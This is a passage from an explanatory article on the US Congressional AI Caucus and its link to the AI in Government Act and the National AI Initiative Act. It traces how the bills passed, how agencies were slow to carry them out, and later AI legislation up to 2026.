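The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and five others, the kind of fragmentation Foster later complained about. ProPublica's *H.R.4625* lists eight cosponsors. The bill died in the Subcommittee on Research and Technology. Its referral there on May 22, 2018, is the last action listed in LegiScan's *Votes*. The proposal returned to the Senate in 2020 as S. 3771, one of six AI bills described in Nixon Peabody's *Congressional activity on artificial intelligence is heating up* (2020).

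### The AI in Government Act

McNerney did better with the AI in Government Act, but the idea began in the Senate. FedScoop reports that a bipartisan group of senators introduced the bill in 2018 and again in 2019. McNerney and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 2575, on May 8, 2019, according to Vote Smart's *Reps. McNerney and Meadows Introduce Legislation to Advance Federal Government's AI Adoption* (2019).

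The bill gave work to three agencies, as its text in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) shows:

- The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, would run an AI Center of Excellence for five years to advise other agencies.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, would have 270 days to issue guidance on buying and using AI, including ways to find and reduce discrimination. Each agency would then have 180 days to publish a plan for following the guidance, or a statement that it did not use AI or expect to.
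- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, would have 18 months to identify the skills that AI jobs require, create or update a job category for them, and forecast how many such employees each agency would need.

The bill placed no duties on private companies.

The House debated the bill on September 14, 2020. McNerney said that as co-chair of the AI Caucus he had heard how federal agencies were using AI or hoped to use it, and he named seven, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Labor. His statement is the most direct link in the official record between the caucus and either law. But he did not say that the caucus had helped write the bill or find votes for it. He thanked Oversight Committee chair Carolyn Maloney of New York, the committee's staff, and three senators.

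Others argued for the bill on grounds that had little to do with the caucus. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, cited an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that automation could save the government up to $41 billion a year. He also said the bill would provide accountability that President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI lacked. Nobody spoke against the bill, and the House passed it by voice vote.

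The bill then remained on the Senate calendar. On October 23, McNerney and Olson promoted it, MeriTalk reported. McNerney hoped the caucus's work would help bring about legislation like his, according to FedScoop, but by then his bill had already passed the House.

Congress put the text of H.R. 2575 into the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, a large spending law enacted on December 27, 2020. GovInfo cites the text as title I of division U of Public Law 116-260. The enacted version, which appears in AGORA's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), matches the one the House passed apart from small changes such as new section numbers. Roll Call reported in 2023 that the bill had passed the House but not the Senate, which is true only of H.R. 2575 as a separate bill.

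McNerney can therefore fairly claim to have sponsored a bill that became law, but the senators have at least as good a claim. A Senate committee approved their version, S. 1363, in November 2019, ten months before the House voted, and Ripon Advance described the two bills as identical.

### The National AI Initiative Act

The second law was broader, and the caucus's co-chairs played a smaller part in it. Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced the National AI Initiative Act on March 12, 2020. U.S. Congress' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, as the first cosponsor, followed by McNerney, Olson and two other members. In the committee's announcement, Johnson thanked Lucas for helping to develop the bill and "many stakeholders" for their advice. The announcement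 named McNerney and Olson but did not mention their caucus.

Johnson and Lucas led the committee that received the bill, so they hardly needed a caucus to move it. By July the House had added it to the annual defense bill, according to the Computing Research Association's *Update on AI Bills in Congress* (2020). The Senate Commerce Committee had meanwhile passed a similar bill that would have created six AI research institutes.

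Trump vetoed the defense bill for reasons unrelated to AI. The House overrode him by 322 votes to 87 on December 28, and the Senate by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2021). The AI provisions became division E of Public Law 116-283, according to the U.S. Code (2020). They probably decided few members' votes on the $740 billion bill.

The law created a federal program to support AI research and education, with a coordinating office in the White House. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks and the Secretary of Commerce to appoint a national advisory committee.

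That committee looks like a revival of the one proposed in the FUTURE of AI Act. The 2017 bill would have required its committee to study how AI could streamline government work in "health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure, and disaster recovery". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the same four areas in the same order among the new committee's duties. Both committees were also to consider displaced workers, rural communities and who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law.

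Whoever drafted the 2020 provision very likely worked from the text of the older bill, which supposedly had no effect. This is the best evidence that some of the caucus's early work became law. But senators had also proposed that bill, and it was before the Senate again in 2020, so the wording may have come through them.

### How agencies carried out the laws

Agencies largely ignored the AI in Government Act's deadlines. In autumn 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched public documents for evidence that the government had done what the act required. It had met none of the four requirements that came with deadlines:

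- OPM had not sent Congress a plan for its work.
- OMB had not issued its guidance.
- Agencies had not published the plans that depended on that guidance.
- OPM had not created the job category or estimated how many AI workers agencies needed.

The search could have missed documents that agencies kept private. But GAO, which could question the agencies directly, confirmed the main failures in its December 2023 report, *Artificial Intelligence*.

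The clearest success of McNerney's law was GSA's AI Center of Excellence, which the government had already started. GAO dates the center to autumn 2019, more than a year before the law, and Maloney had told the House that the bill would "codify" it.

OPM published its list of skills in July 2023, about a year late. Rep. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, later complained at a hearing that it still had not created the job category or identified gaps in the AI workforce. "We're still waiting," she said, according to MeriTalk. In February 2024, Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) reported that OPM was still behind. GAO found that by May OPM had produced the estimates and forecasts but not the job category.

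OMB released its guidance in March 2024, about two and a half years late and five months after President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI. Agencies responded much better this time. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86 percent of large agencies had submitted a plan or a statement about their use of AI. By contrast, only 12 percent of the agencies covered by an earlier executive order had published the plans it required. The higher compliance was probably due to pressure from the White House, because the statute alone had not produced it.

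The act's legal mandate for the center was due to expire in December 2025, five years after enactment, but OMB must update its guidance every two years until 2037. McNerney had told the House that agencies' plans would have to address privacy, but in 2026 GAO found that OMB's guidance still did not fully address the privacy risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*.

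The National AI Initiative Act fared better. The White House opened the new office in January 2021, the month the law took effect, and NIST released its risk framework two years later, roughly on schedule. The Commerce Department didn't establish the advisory committee until April 2022, three months after the committee's first report was due. The program runs until January 2031, and according to a House Science Committee (2026) hearing document, that committee will consider renewing the act.

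### Would Congress have acted anyway?

Congress would probably have passed something close to both laws without the caucus. The AI in Government Act had Senate sponsors before McNerney took it up, and the leaders of a committee backed the National AI Initiative Act. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, promoted McNerney's bill as co-chair of the separate Senate AI Caucus. He called the bill "the most significant AI policy change ever passed by Congress" in Vote Smart's *House Passes Gardner, Schatz, Portman, Harris Bipartisan Legislation*, which seems overstated given how little agencies did about it over the next three years.

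The caucus may still have helped in ways that left no record. An aide who had attended one of its briefings would have understood the bills more quickly and might have advised a member to support them. Having McNerney and Olson on the same bill also showed members of both parties that it was safe to back. But a voice vote doesn't record how each member voted, so nobody can check whether caucus members were more likely to support McNerney's bill. There was also little opposition to overcome, since the bill placed no requirements on companies and was meant to save taxpayers money.

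The caucus's main goal was to educate Congress, so Congress's attention to AI is a fairer test of it than legislation. Tudorache, who had contacted McNerney in 2021, thought it did poorly on that test. He told Roll Call that briefings and questions had steadily widened the group of members in the European Parliament who understood the concerns about AI, but that in the United States "it remained that handful of lawmakers, until ChatGPT came out".

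Tudorache was defending Europe's approach, and his comparison is not quite fair, because his colleagues had a draft law to consider. He also overlooked a busy year in Washington. *House Advances Half a Dozen New AI Bills*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes a burst of activity in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Still, a handful of lawmakers could write that many bills, so the burst doesn't show that interest in AI was widespread in Congress.

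Events after ChatGPT's release support Tudorache's view. By September 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had held three closed-door briefings for senators and planned as many as ten forums with experts. In the House, Speaker Kevin McCarthy had asked Jay Obernolte, a California Republican trained in computer science, to lead an informal group on AI. The caucus had offered briefings for years without getting the leaders of either chamber to do anything like this, but ChatGPT, which members could try for themselves, prompted them to act within months.

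The caucus had not created a large constituency for AI policy, but when one appeared, some of the people who took charge had worked with the caucus's leaders before. Young, who had proposed the FUTURE of AI Act with Delaney and Olson, was one of the senators Schumer asked to draw up proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had cosponsored the House bill, later helped lead the House task force.

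### The caucus after McNerney

Eshoo continued the briefings in 2023, and the guests included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They were better known than the 2019 speakers, but the caucus was still learning about AI from companies that sold it.

In February 2024, House leaders set up a bipartisan task force on AI, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. The task force's 24 members included Eshoo and Beyer, who were then leaders of the caucus. Their selection suggests that House leaders valued their knowledge of the subject. But House leaders created a new advisory body when they could have turned to the caucus.

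The caucus's later chairs have carried some bills from one Congress to the next. Eshoo first introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers lasting access to shared computing power and data. The caucus had taken up that cause with SeedAI under McNerney. Obernolte, now one of the caucus's four chairs, has since taken over as the bill's sponsor. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, said in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement* that the bill had been "ready for the finish line" in the previous Congress.

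In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved it along with nine other AI bills, which are listed in the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. One of the nine would write into law the federal center that develops AI standards and studies the risks of advanced systems. The committee approved that bill unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

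A month later, Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act, a much stronger measure than either 2020 law. It would require the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits, report serious safety incidents and assess catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Depending on its final wording, the act could limit state laws such as McNerney's SB 813.

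Obernolte helps to lead the caucus, but that alone is not a reason to credit it with all of this. He also chairs the Science Committee's Subcommittee on Research and Technology, which has the same name as the subcommittee where the FUTURE of AI Act died in 2018. As subcommittee chair, he has a say over which AI bills get a hearing, a power that neither Delaney nor McNerney had as co-chair of the caucus.
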